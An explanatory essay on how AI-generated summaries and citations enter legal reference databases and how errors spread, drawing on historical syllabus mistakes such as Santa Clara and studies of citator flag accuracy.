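# AI-generated summaries and citations in trusted reference databases: how errors spread and how they can be contained

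## How reference databases are built and where machine-written text enters

A reference database is a collection of documents that professionals consult instead of tracking down each original. An American lawyer who wants to read a court's decision usually opens Westlaw or Lexis, the two large subscription services, or CourtListener, a free collection that the nonprofit Free Law Project maintains. Biologists use protein databases in much the same way. Editors have long added summaries, subject labels and warnings to these collections, and readers depend on those additions to find what they need.

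Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write some of the text added to legal databases. LawNext's *Free Legal Research Startup descrybe.ai Now Has AI Summaries* (2024) described a US service whose search results show a model's summary of each matching opinion, with the full text one click away. CanLII, Canada's national case-law database, has since added more than 950,000 such summaries, according to Lexum's *New Bilingual AI-Generated Summaries Added to Case Law and Legislation Collections*. Lawyers and litigants have also filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot invented, and some of these invented cases have ended up in court decisions, which the databases then take in.

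### What makes a database authoritative

A reference database gets most of its authority from routine work. Someone has to decide which documents belong in the collection, clean them up, update them when the issuing body publishes a correction, and give each one a permanent citation. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) describes how much of this work there is in law. Courts release blurry scans, line numbers get mixed into the text, and no single provider holds everything. Someone also has to record which later rulings limit or replace each decision. On its sales page for Westlaw, *Research with total confidence*, Thomson Reuters promises a "rigorous editorial process" that checks every case for accuracy and indexes it properly.

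The stable citation "505 U.S. 833" refers to page 833 of volume 505 of the Supreme Court's official reports, and it will still refer to that page in fifty years. A judge, an opposing lawyer and software can all use it to find the same page.

Ingestion is the step at which a database takes in a document, splits it into fields such as court, date and parties, links its citations and makes it searchable. Software can recognise the form of a citation much more easily than it can check whether the cited case exists or supports the sentence that cites it.

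### One opinion and the text around it

In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, 505 U.S. 833 (1992), the Supreme Court let states regulate abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb, so long as the rules placed no "undue burden" on the woman. The justices' opinion is the primary text, the document that carries the authority itself, as a statute or an experimental result does. Nearly everything else on the reader's screen is derivative content, which a person or program made from a primary text to describe, sort or rate it.

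A headnote is a short statement of a point of law placed before the opinion, usually written by an editor. Lawyers often call a headnote that covers the whole case a syllabus. At Westlaw, according to Thomson Reuters, attorney editors summarise each legal issue in a published opinion and file it under a Key Number, a code in the company's classification of US law. Lexis takes the wording of its headnotes directly from the opinion, as *LexisNexis Headnotes* on the legal research blog Hunter's Query explains. A person or program still chooses which sentence to use. Librarians at Stanford Law School tell students to use headnotes to find cases and never to cite them. Copyright law also distinguishes headnotes from opinions, since the Supreme Court held in 1888, as Koenecke and colleagues note, that the publishers of court reports could own their headnotes but not the opinions.

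The flag next to the case name comes from a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and marks whether they followed, limited or overruled it. Lexis's citator is called Shepard's, and Westlaw's is called KeyCite. The flag is important for *Casey* because the Supreme Court overruled the decision in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, but the text of the 1992 opinion has not changed. A reader who trusts only primary text, and reads only this opinion, will learn a rule that is no longer law.

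A language model writes an AI summary of a case from the text of the court's opinion. If the model had only the 1992 opinion in *Casey*, its summary might be accurate in every sentence and still leave out *Dobbs*, the 2022 decision that overruled *Casey*.

A database can add derivative content without using editors or AI. In 2022, CourtListener began showing summaries for 370,000 opinions. Its software had collected them from the short descriptions that later judges wrote when citing those opinions, and readers can open the decision each summary came from. Lissner (2022), in *Important Opinions on CourtListener are Now Summarized by the Top Experts*, gives the example of *Strickland v. Washington*, the most-cited opinion in the collection, which has 1,732 summaries in 214 groups.

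### How a language model uses a database

A language model on its own answers from its training. With retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the model first searches a collection and then writes its answer from the passages it finds. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares the difference to that between a closed-book and an open-book exam. If asked for the year of an obscure case, a model without retrieval may make up a plausible year, while a RAG system can look it up.

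The work goes in four steps.

1. **Index.** Software cuts every document into passages, often a few hundred characters long, and typically turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that puts passages of similar meaning close together.
2. **Search.** The system turns the user's question into a vector too and fetches the nearest passages. Some systems match keywords instead, or do both.
3. **Rank.** It orders the passages by a relevance score and keeps the top few.
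4. **Write.** Those passages go to the language model along with the question, and the model composes an answer.

Legal documents resemble one another so closely that searching by similarity often finds the wrong one. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, ran a standard retrieval system on 362 non-disclosure agreements and found that over 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong agreement. They then had a language model write a summary of about 150 characters for each document and attached it to every passage from that document before indexing. This greatly reduced the mismatch, but it also added machine-written text that users may never see. If a summary names the wrong party, every passage from that document carries the mistake into the search.

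Ranking is also subject to source bias, the tendency of search systems to rank machine-written passages above human-written passages of the same meaning, or the reverse. Similar wording also doesn't show whether a legal rule still holds. Magesh and colleagues show Lexis+ AI, the research assistant from LexisNexis, answering a question about abortion law with *Casey*'s undue burden standard after *Dobbs* had overruled it. The passages it retrieved presumably matched the wording of the question closely.

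More recent systems still make such errors. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight combinations of search method and language model on the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code. Across these tests, 8% to 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference answer contradicted or did not support. Changing only the search method, from keywords to vectors, cut one model's rate on the civil code from 41% to 14% and raised another's from 8% to 22%. I would not read much into either change alone, but together they suggest that the language model is not the only cause of these errors.

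These systems use derivative content, as human readers do. Thomson Reuters' *Legal research meets generative AI* explains that Westlaw's model "relies heavily" on headnotes, Key Numbers and KeyCite.

Mistakes are harder to remove from a trained model than from a search index used for retrieval. A publisher can take a bad record out of an index tomorrow, and the next search will not find it. Training uses an enormous body of text to adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and these contain no such entry to delete. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removing a document's influence normally means taking it out of the dataset and training a new model, which is often prohibitively expensive. There are cheaper methods, called "unlearning", but Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object in *Position* that many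 of them only stop a model from giving a particular answer, and that exact removal is rarely attainable for large models.

### The path of an error

A machine-written summary could misdescribe a holding. A lawyer might then copy the description into a filing, and a judge who is short of time might adopt it in a decision. Once the database ingests the decision, the error is part of a primary text that carries a court's name and its own citation. A research tool may then retrieve it, or a developer may train a model on it.

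Every link in that chain needs its own evidence, and the evidence is uneven.

There is little evidence of errors passing from derived records into court filings. In the famous incidents, a chatbot invented a case that had no database record behind it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a closer example from a federal court in October 2026, in which the person responsible for several filings conceded that some of the legal propositions in them came from an AI tool on Westlaw and had not been checked. But the tool had generated that answer on request; it was not a summary stored in the database.

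The same paper cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters in which someone caught AI errors, 1,264 of them from 2026 alone. The documented cases include judges' own orders, which shows that errors can pass from filings into decisions but not how often they do. There is also at least one clear instance of invented text passing from a decision into legal databases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both briefly carried the text of an invented case, *Varghese*, after a judge attached it to a 2023 sanctions order.

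Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise for Legal* (2026) announced that AI agents on Google's platform can search CourtListener's federal court filings as well as its case law. A bad citation in a filing could therefore reach an agent even if no judge has adopted it, though this doesn't show that one has misled an agent this way.

The need for separate evidence is clearest in training, where finding errors in a dataset does not show that models learn them. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched a public legal dataset for errors in EU laws that the EU had officially corrected. Of the 2,082 errors the search could test, 1,989 were still there in uncorrected form. Gracia then tested whether models learn the errors by comparing a model trained on a larger legal collection that includes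 the dataset with the general model it was developed from. Gracia expected the legal model to favour the erroneous wording at least five percentage points more often, but it favoured that wording in 53.0% of pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model.

Chains like this often break before an error reaches the end. If one error in ten passed each of four links (an invented figure), one in ten thousand would get through. But a single database record can have thousands of readers, so even a low rate per reading can let many errors through.

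### Three kinds of error, by what catches them

The simplest error to catch is fabricated authority, a cited case or quotation that does not exist. A lookup catches an invented case if it compares the case name as well as the volume and page numbers. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a model that cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at that page is actually *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Catching an invented quotation requires searching the text of the opinion.

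Misstated authority is a real source cited for something it does not say. Hicks (2026) warns in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that CourtListener's own lookup tool cannot detect this error, and that the remedy is to read the case carefully. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested fourteen configurations of leading models on citations that the researchers had corrupted. The models caught 93–100% of the errors when the researchers swapped in a different case, but only 37–61% in court opinions when they changed just the page number. The best checker in Liu and colleagues' tests found 84.4% of the planted errors, but its overall score implies that more than half of its warnings were wrong.

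A citation can also point to authority that is no longer good law. *Casey* exists and holds what people cite it for, so a reader can learn that its status has changed only from outside the opinion, normally from a citator. Official corrections create the same problem. The French text of an EU directive on road transport workers originally required employers to keep records for at least one year. A correction changed this to two years, but anyone who checks an answer of "one year" against the original publication will find it confirmed.

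Gracia showed five language models 59 such pairs of passages and asked which version applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, which is close to chance. With a date and the word "corrigendum" (an official correction) attached, the four larger models were right in 99–100% of cases. The label more or less revealed the answer, but a citator flag does the same for a lawyer.

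All three kinds of error can appear in one document. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known tracker of these incidents. His entry for *Lewis v. Eagle County*, a Colorado federal case from November 2025, lists four fabricated cases, four misrepresented ones and one repealed law. Checking that the cases exist would have caught four of the nine errors. The fine and costs came to $28,000.

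### Contamination without falsehood

Contamination is the presence of machine-written derivative content in a collection whose users take it for primary or human-checked text. The content can be accurate and still count as contamination. Even if a machine-written summary of *Casey* contains no false sentences, a reader who stops there is relying on a model's choice of what mattered in a long opinion, and checking the summary's claims won't show her what it left out. If she believes an editor wrote it, she also gives it trust that the editors earned on other text.

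The same summary can therefore contaminate one collection and not another, depending on what readers take it for. This is why a record needs a provenance label, a mark showing who or what made it, from which source, and whether a person checked it. Free Law Project has adopted part of this as a rule. *Announcing Free Law Project's AI Policies* (Gao, 2026) requires developers to label AI-generated content and sets out the principle that a person must take responsibility for every work product.

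Contamination becomes recursive when derived text is used to produce more derived text. For example, a model might write keywords for a court opinion from another model's summary without reading the opinion itself. Model collapse is a related effect in training, in which models trained on their predecessors' output lose variety and accuracy over successive generations.

### Copies are not extra witnesses

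People check a doubtful statement by looking for it in a second record, which works if that record was prepared independently. Suppose each of two records is wrong one time in twenty. If different people each worked from the original and their mistakes are unrelated, both records will be wrong about one time in four hundred. If the second was copied from the first, both will be wrong one time in twenty, and finding the statement in both is no better evidence than finding it in one.

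Errors often keep circulating on the web after they have been corrected at the source. Gracia found at least 124 corrected errors from EU law still online in their old form, on pages from 85 sites, and 113 of them appeared outside EU websites. A reader who finds the same wrong figure on three of those sites may feel sure of it, even though all three copies come from one misprint in the Official Journal.

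Two summaries by the same language model are a harder case. The model may have processed the opinion afresh each time, so neither summary is a copy, but it is likely to make mistakes on the same passages. Gracia's study has the same weakness. Its two readers, both the same AI model, agreed 95.8% of the time when sorting corrections into serious and minor, but this agreement means less than it would between independent readers. Gracia names the reliance on one model as the study's main limit.

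## Headnotes written by people: two Supreme Court reports that misled later readers

Summaries written by people misled American lawyers long before computers wrote any. Two of the best-known examples are by John Chandler Bancroft Davis, who was the US Supreme Court's ninth Reporter of Decisions in the late nineteenth century. The Reporter edits the Court's opinions for the official *United States Reports* and writes the syllabus that precedes each one. Frank Wagner, the Court's fifteenth Reporter, criticizes both examples in *How Not to Write a Syllabus*.

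### *Hawley v. Diller* and the origin of the disclaimer

*Hawley v. Diller* (1900) was about public land that the government sold for its timber. A buyer filed a claim, paid, and waited for a patent, the document that transfers title. In *Hawley*, the federal land office had cancelled a fraudulent claim before any patent was issued, although the claimant had already sold the land. The Court held that the office had the power to do this. Davis's syllabus gave a broader rule, that nobody who bought from a claimant before the patent was issued could count as a good-faith purchaser. Courts usually let good-faith purchasers, who paid without knowing of the seller's fraud, keep the land.

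Six years later, the government tried to use the broader rule in a suit to cancel a set of timber patents. It claimed that the original claimants had obtained the patents by fraud. The Detroit Timber & Lumber Company, which had bought the land, replied that it had known nothing about any fraud. Government lawyers cited the *Hawley* syllabus to argue that the company had bought too early to have any protection.

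The Court rejected this in *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), explaining that a headnote is "not the work of the court, nor does it state its decision". It is "simply the work of the reporter, gives his understanding of the decision", and exists for the convenience of lawyers using the reports. The Court added that, in any case, the reporter had misinterpreted the scope of *Hawley* in this headnote.

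Those are separate reasons, and the first would have defeated the government even if Davis had summarised the case perfectly. The second reason concerns an ordinary misstatement of authority. The syllabus omitted a limit on the holding, and limits are easy to lose in a summary. Wagner describes writing a syllabus as boiling the opinion down to the "bare bones". A rule usually still reads well without the circumstances it depends on, but it then seems to cover more cases than the court had in mind.

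The error reached the government's argument in the Supreme Court but went no further. It was unusually likely to be caught there because the company stood to lose its land if nobody objected, and the judges were reading a summary of their own court's recent work.

*Detroit Timber* is also the reason for a notice that now appears at the top of every syllabus in a slip opinion, the version the Court releases first. The notice cites the 1906 case and states that the syllabus "constitutes no part of the opinion of the Court" and that the Reporter has prepared it for readers' convenience. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg therefore called *Detroit Timber* "the most frequently cited of all Supreme Court cases".

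### *Santa Clara* and the corporate person

Davis's other famous syllabus is older and did far more to shape the law. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), California counties were trying to collect taxes from a railroad. The state let most owners, but not railroads, deduct a mortgage from the taxable value of their property. The company objected under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws. This argument required a corporation to count as a person.

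Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for a unanimous Court, did not decide whether corporations were persons under the equal protection clause. He threw out the tax on the narrow ground that state officials had wrongly included the fences along the track in the assessment. Yet Davis began the syllabus with the sentence "The defendant Corporations are persons within the intent of the clause." He gave his source in the statement of facts. Before argument, Chief Justice Morrison Waite had told the lawyers that the Court did not wish to hear them on whether the amendment applied to these corporations. "We are all of the opinion that it does," Waite said.

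A reader of the volume would therefore have found the rule in the summary, followed by an anecdote about it and an opinion in which the Court never mentions the rule.

According to Wagner, generations of commentators took this as proof that Davis had made the rule up. A librarian at the Court later found evidence against that in C. Peter Magrath's 1963 biography of Chief Justice Waite. Davis had written to Waite to ask "whether I correctly caught your words". Waite answered that the memo "expresses with sufficient accuracy what was said before the argument began". He let Davis decide whether the remark needed to be mentioned in the report, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question in the decision".

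Waite must have written this after the decision, since he refers to it as finished. Reclaim Democracy's *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (2012), a campaign group's annotated copy of the case, dates the argument to 26–29 January 1886 and the decision to 10 May, so Waite was confirming a remark he had made more than three months earlier. That leaves some doubt about his exact words, but little about the gist.

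Wagner criticises Davis fairly mildly. He thinks Davis acted on the Chief Justice's authority, and that the Court ratified the rule in later decisions. On this view, Davis's mistake was to go outside the opinion he was supposed to summarise. Harkins is much harsher in *The Uneasy Relationship of Hobby Lobby, Conestoga Wood, the Affordable Care Act*, accusing Davis of stating "knowingly, and falsely" that the Court had settled the question. He also argues that Justice Stephen Field, a friend of the railroads, used the headnote to fix corporate personhood in constitutional law while other justices were still calling the issue undecided.

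Waite's letter supports part of each account. It shows that the remark was real and that Davis did not invent it. In the letter, Waite also told Davis plainly that the Court had avoided the constitutional question, so Davis had every reason to know that the point was not part of the decision. Davis quoted Waite accurately in the statement of facts, but he repeated the substance in the syllabus without identifying the speaker or the occasion. That was misleading because lawyers read a syllabus as a list of what the court decided. Waite had left Davis free to mention the remark, but that is hard to read as permission to present it as a ruling. Nothing in the letters shows that Davis meant to deceive anyone, so Harkins's "knowingly" is better supported as a claim about what Davis had been told than as a claim about his motives.

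Magrath wrote that if Davis, the Reporter, had left the remark out, the case "would have been lost to history".

### How the rule spread

The Court was citing *Santa Clara* for corporate personhood within three years. In *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith* (1889), a railroad challenged an Iowa law that made it pay double for livestock killed on unfenced track. Field, who wrote the opinion, accepted that the railroad was a person under the Fourteenth Amendment but ruled against it. Harkins finds the same pattern in all of Field's early opinions on the subject. Because the corporations lost every time, Field never had to explain why they had the rights of human beings.

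Field almost certainly knew in 1886 that the Court had not decided the question. Harkins notes that in a companion case to *Santa Clara*, Field complained that the question was of "transcendent importance" and would keep coming back until the Court "authoritatively decided" it.

Harlan's later conduct is the best evidence for Wagner's side. Ten years after writing the *Santa Clara* opinion, he treated corporate personhood as settled in his opinion in *Covington & Lexington Turnpike Road Co. v. Sandford* (1896), and cited *Santa Clara* for it. If the headnote had misrepresented the justices' views, he was as well placed as anyone to object. Older law also supports Wagner's side. Harkins cites Supreme Court decisions from the 1820s that read "person" in a treaty and in a criminal statute to include corporations, and Magrath thought that Waite had taken the idea for granted.

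By 1978, many citations supported the point. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted what companies could spend to influence referendums. The majority observed that corporations had counted as persons under the Fourteenth Amendment "for almost a century", and cited both *Santa Clara* and *Covington*, which itself relies on *Santa Clara*. Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented, disliked how the Court had reached the rule, but he too believed that it had done so in *Santa Clara*. He wrote that the Court had decided the matter early on "with neither argument nor discussion".

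The Supreme Court can make a rule binding by following it, whereas a scientific error stays an error however many papers repeat it. Corporate personhood became law through *Beckwith*, *Covington* and their successors, regardless of what Davis should have written in 1886, and correcting his syllabus now would not undo it. This is what Wagner means by ratification, and it seems right as a description of the law today.

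It doesn't supply the reasoning that the Court skipped. Justice William O. Douglas complained in a 1949 dissent that *Santa Clara* had "no history, logic, or reason given to support that view". Harkins thinks that the missing reasoning still causes problems for courts. In 2013 two federal appeals courts considered whether a business corporation could claim religious freedom, in cases about employers' health insurance and contraception. They reached opposite results, and eleven judges wrote eight opinions between them. Davis's syllabus isn't the only possible cause, since judges might have disagreed about religious corporations even if the Court had written a thorough opinion in 1886, but such an opinion would have given them some reasons to argue about.

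### The Key Number System

Davis wrote for the Supreme Court's own reports, but most American lawyers came to know headnotes through a private company that John B. West founded in St. Paul, Minnesota. West's first legal publication, in 1876, was a weekly called *The Syllabi*. Within about a decade, his company was publishing appeals court decisions from across the country, with headnotes in a common format.

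The Key Number System made those headnotes searchable on paper. The company grouped all headnotes with the same Key Number in volumes called digests. A lawyer in Ohio who had found one useful case could take the number from its headnote and look up decisions on the same point from Texas or Maine. She would read dozens of headnotes before opening an opinion, and she would never read the opinions whose headnotes sounded irrelevant.

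This way of working carried over to computers. When Westlaw started in 1975, users could search only headnotes. West added the full text of opinions later. The headnotes are still valuable enough that Thomson Reuters, which bought West in 1996, sued a start-up called Ross Intelligence over copying them.

An editor can therefore mislead a researcher by misstating the point, as Davis did in *Hawley*, or by stating it correctly but filing it under a number where nobody who needs it will look. The second mistake is harder to notice because a researcher cannot see the cases missing from her list.

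Research on headnotes has tended to focus on how publishers classify them. For *The Case for Curation* (2013), the law librarian Susan Nevelow Mart took matching headnotes from ninety important federal and state cases and traced each one through West's digest, which people had classified, and the Lexis equivalent, which relied mainly on algorithms. The human-built digest led to more relevant cases. This is good evidence that editors are valuable as indexers, but it doesn't show how often their headnotes misstate the law, because a headnote that overstates a holding could still lead to the right cases. There doesn't seem to be a published error rate for West's headnotes, so it is hard to say whether a machine-written summary is better or worse than the headnotes lawyers have relied on for over a century.

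### West Virginia, where the court writes the syllabus

The justices in *Detroit Timber* acknowledged that some states treat headnotes differently. West Virginia is the clearest surviving example. Article VIII, section 4 of its constitution requires the state's highest court "to prepare a syllabus of the points adjudicated in each case" in which a majority joins a written opinion. The court writes these numbered points itself. In *Walker v. Doe* (2001) it said it would use them to state new points of law, and in *State v. McKinley* (2014) it ranked signed opinions with new syllabus points highest as precedent.

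Under this system a lawyer may quote the syllabus as the court's own statement of law, and West Virginia lawyers routinely quote its points by number. Relying on a headnote, as the government did in *Detroit Timber*, would not be a mistake there. The court can still write a syllabus point that is broader than its reasoning, but it cannot then blame the wording on a reporter.

The arrangement also makes inventing a syllabus point more serious. Dickerson (2026), in *Justices ask lawyer about 'significant errors' in AI filing*, reported that the state's justices had confronted a lawyer from the Northern Panhandle over a filing with misquotations and "fabricated" syllabus points. An invented syllabus point in West Virginia is fabricated authority because it attributes to a court a rule of law that the court never adopted, whereas an invented headnote in a federal case would misdescribe the law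 in words that have no authority anyway.

Syllabus points are probably easy for a language model to imitate because they are short, follow a standard format and appear in many later opinions. The same qualities make a fake quick to expose. A clerk can open the cited case, find the numbered point and compare the wording in a minute or two, whereas checking a paraphrase of a long opinion requires reading it.

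### What approval and the disclaimer achieved

The US Supreme Court kept the Reporter's syllabus but added a review before publication. The draft now goes to the justice who wrote the majority opinion and that justice's clerks. Wagner has no doubt that *Detroit Timber* prompted this review and the insistence on strict accuracy.

The modern rule is a stronger safeguard than the one Davis used in 1886, when he consulted Waite, who had made the remark but had not written the opinion. Under the modern rule, the *Santa Clara* syllabus would have gone to Harlan, who knew what he had left out of the opinion. Harlan might still have approved it, given what he wrote in *Covington*. An author's approval shows that the author accepts the summary, but not that everything in it comes from the opinion. Wagner recalls that Ginsburg used to add facts and reasoning to the drafts he sent her.

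Readers occasionally wrote to Wagner to complain that a syllabus had misread an opinion. He sent each complaint to the chambers that had approved the text, and each time they left the syllabus unchanged. This is somewhat reassuring, but the chambers were rechecking summaries they had already approved. The review is also practical only because the Court issues around sixty signed opinions a year and the justices who write them work in the same building. Judges will not review CanLII's 950,000 machine-written summaries this way.

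Correcting an old syllabus is harder still. The Court invites readers to report "typographical or other formal errors" before an opinion goes to press. In 2004, an angry correspondent demanded that Wagner fix the *Santa Clara* syllabus. Wagner replied that he couldn't, because the Court had no procedure for correcting errors of substance in a syllabus that old. He also thought the Court didn't need one, given the notice that the syllabus is not part of the opinion.

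Much therefore depends on the notice. It is incomplete as a provenance label because it names the author but omits that the chambers that produced the opinion have checked the text. It does settle what a lawyer may cite, and a court can point to it when someone gets this wrong. But it seems to have had little effect on what people read. Ginsburg believed that the syllabus was often all that busy judges and lawyers had time to read. In 2004 Thomas Bruce, the director of Cornell's Legal Information Institute, which publishes the Court's opinions online, told a meeting of reporters that his readership figures tended to support her view.

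Wagner was more worried when lawyers asked him whether they could cite the syllabus instead of the opinion, which happened a few times during his years in the job. The answer was already in the notice at the top of the slip opinion, and the question suggested to him that they thought the two texts differed.

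## Citators: how often the warning flags on cases are wrong

Citator flags have a published error rate, unlike West's headnotes. In 2018 Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, compared three citators and found that even the best of them had missed or mislabelled a third of the negative treatments in his sample. These errors are harder to catch than a bad headnote because, as with *Casey*, reading the opinion won't show whether the flag is right.

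### From a lawyer's list to coloured flags

Simon Greenleaf, who practised law in Gray, Maine, early in the nineteenth century, published the first American list of overruled cases in 1821. It contained some 600 cases that courts had overruled, doubted or limited. Ogden (1993), in *Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law*, recounts that Greenleaf had once argued from an English decision, only for the court to tell him that a later case had overruled it. Justice Joseph Story of the Supreme Court, who sent him additions to the list, warned that judges sometimes hinted at doubts about an earlier case while "so mixing up their remarks" that it was hard to tell what they had done to it.

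Frank Shepard, a publishing salesman, built a business in the 1870s selling lists of the later authorities that cited each case. Lawyers still call checking a case "Shepardizing" it. Westlaw introduced KeyCite in the 1990s, according to LexisNexis' *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research*, and Bloomberg Law later added a third citator, BCite.

To make a flag, an editor or program first finds every passage in a new opinion that refers to an earlier case, sometimes only by a short name or "id." Someone then judges how the court treated that case. The court may have overruled it, criticised its reasoning, or distinguished it, which means finding the facts or the law different enough that the earlier rule doesn't apply. The citator records this judgment as a phrase and a colour. On both Shepard's and KeyCite, red means a case is no longer good law and yellow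 means it has had some negative treatment. Shepard's also uses orange for questioned validity, green for positive treatment, and blue for substantial discussion.

Shepard's and KeyCite can label the same passage differently. Kirschenfeld (2016), in *Yellow Flag Fever*, gives the example of *Mulhall v. Advance Security*, a 1994 federal appeals decision. Both services showed a yellow warning and picked the same later case as the most damaging, but Shepard's label was "criticized by" and KeyCite's was "declined to follow by". Meanwhile, Bad Law Bot, a simple program from the research company Fastcase that searched opinions for standard phrases, had found a court describing *Mulhall* as "overruled on other grounds", meaning on a different point from the one the court was citing it for.

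### Hellyer's count

Hellyer began with 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, published in January 1984. He collected all 357 later citations of them that Shepard's, KeyCite or BCite had marked as negative, and read the citing opinions to decide which labels were right. He marked fairly generously. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), which reused his annotations, explains that he accepted more than one label where reasonable experts might differ, and marked some relationships as ambiguous.

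Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reports that Shepard's failed on 33% of 357 relationships between cases, KeyCite on 38% and BCite on 72%. A failure could be an omission, a positive or neutral label on a negative treatment, or the wrong negative label, such as "distinguished" for a case the court had overruled. All three citators labeled the treatment negative in only 53 of the relationships and agreed on its type in only 40.

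The omissions are probably the less harmful part of these totals. LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?*, a review of the study, notes that they involved unpublished decisions, which usually carry less weight as precedent. The editors had more trouble judging the passages than finding them. The US Supreme Court later overruled four cases in the sample. Every citator mislabelled at least one of those overrulings, and one mislabelled three.

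Hellyer showed his results to the three companies before publication and answered some of their criticisms in the article. He also addressed the possible objection that the results were one librarian's opinion, noting that at least one citator contradicted another for almost 90% of the negative labels he reviewed, and that none of the three had marked any treatment as open to interpretation. He wrote that citators "can be reliable or they can be idiosyncratic, but they can't be both," in a passage quoted in Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026).

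That reply works well against the claim that the citators were all correct. It supports the individual scores less well, because a disagreement between two citators doesn't show which one was wrong. The gap between 33% and 38% is too small to justify ranking Shepard's above KeyCite, but differences of judgment can't easily explain BCite's result.

The sample also leaves out any negative treatment that all three citators missed, so the true share of missed treatments must be at least somewhat higher, though the study can't show by how much. The failure rates cover only citations that at least one service considered negative, and a single flag on a case can be based on dozens of citations, so the rates don't mean that a third of the flags on a lawyer's screen are wrong.

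False warnings seem to have been much rarer than misses and wrong descriptions. Demir and Canbaz could find the text of the citing opinion for 239 of the relationships that Hellyer had not marked as ambiguous, and only ten of these were not negative at all.

### How one wrong label produces others

Hellyer found that mislabelled overrulings could cause errors in the records of other cases. A small New Jersey test shows how a citator can get the right flag from a faulty record, and how easily it could have got the wrong one. For NJLLA's *Three citators*, a law librarian looked up 30 New Jersey cases that a later court had at least partly disapproved. One was *D.Y.F.S. v. R.G.*, a 2008 appeals decision involving the state's child welfare agency.

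The state's supreme court overruled *R.G.* in *D.Y.F.S. v. G.M.* KeyCite recorded *G.M.* as merely citing *R.G.*, and BCite didn't list *G.M.* among the citing cases. In 2010 an appeals court pointed out in *D.Y.F.S. v. N.S.* that *G.M.* had overruled *R.G.*, and both services marked *R.G.* as negative because of that remark. By the time of the test, KeyCite's flag on *R.G.* was the right colour, but its entry for *G.M.* was still wrong. A lawyer who checked *R.G.* before the 2010 decision would presumably have seen no red flag.

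A wrong label on one case can also lead to wrong labels on others. LexisNexis (2025) says Shepard's puts an orange "At Risk" signal on a case that relied on another case for a point of law that a later case overruled. The company has built these alerts into its AI assistant. If forty decisions relied on *R.G.* and an editor recorded the overruling of *R.G.* as an ordinary citation, none of the forty would get the orange warning. If the editor recorded an overruling that never happened, all forty might get a false warning.

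### Newer tests of the same products

No independent test on Hellyer's scale seems to have appeared since, so his figures are best treated as a baseline for human editing in 2018. The companies may have fixed many of the errors. When the New Jersey librarian rechecked BCite in August 2011, it had changed five of the eighteen treatments it had wrongly called positive.

The more recent numbers come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026) compared the flags on 1,000 cases from one search about the admissibility of evidence. Shepard's had red flags on 2.6% of them and KeyCite on 2.4%. LexisNexis concludes that both identify bad law at nearly the same rate, but the comparison doesn't show whether the red flags are on the same cases or whether they are correct.

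John Rizner, who led the development of a rival citator at the software company Filevine, compared the negative treatments that Westlaw and Lexis listed for one case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*. Among reported opinions, Westlaw listed 28 and Lexis 13, and Rizner put the overlap at about 41%. If he divided the number of shared decisions by the total number of distinct decisions, the services had twelve in common, and Lexis had only one that Westlaw lacked. Westlaw's sixteen extra decisions could be real negative treatments that Lexis missed or neutral citations that Westlaw marked too harshly. Rizner's count doesn't show which, and one case chosen by a competitor is weak evidence about either product.

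### Flags without human editors

Automated citators are older than chatbots. Fastcase's staff checked 3,800 of the cases that Bad Law Bot had marked as negative against KeyCite, which had a red flag on 3,465 of them (91%) and no flag at all on 108. Bad Law Bot's phrase search therefore found much of the same bad law as an established citator, but it depends on some judge having used one of the standard phrases.

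Language models can also read passages in which the court never says "overruled". Demir and Canbaz tested four models against Hellyer's annotations. Each model received the names of the two cases and text from the later one, then chose a label from either five broad categories or about sixteen detailed ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad categories, with 79.1% correct, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did best on the detailed ones, with 67.7%.

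The 79.1% is only about 14 points above the 65% that a program would have scored by answering "limited or distinguished" every time, since that answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 relationships. The category that matters most to a lawyer covers cases that were overruled, reversed or otherwise invalidated. Gemini found 21 of the 30 in that category and raised four false warnings.

Some of the errors are disputable. One court complained that the rule in *In re Matthews* led to "unintended and inequitable results" and declined to follow it. A model classified this as criticism, while Hellyer's label was "not followed", and a lawyer would learn much the same from either. Demir and Canbaz also describe the input as selected paragraphs in one place and the full opinion in another, so it is unclear how hard the task was. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

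Finding an overruled case in a long opinion is harder than labelling one that someone has already picked out. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested models on 236 pairs of overruling and overruled cases. When a decision overturned several precedents, the models often named only one. They also confused the overruled case with others that the opinion only mentioned, and sometimes named a case that did not appear in the opinion.

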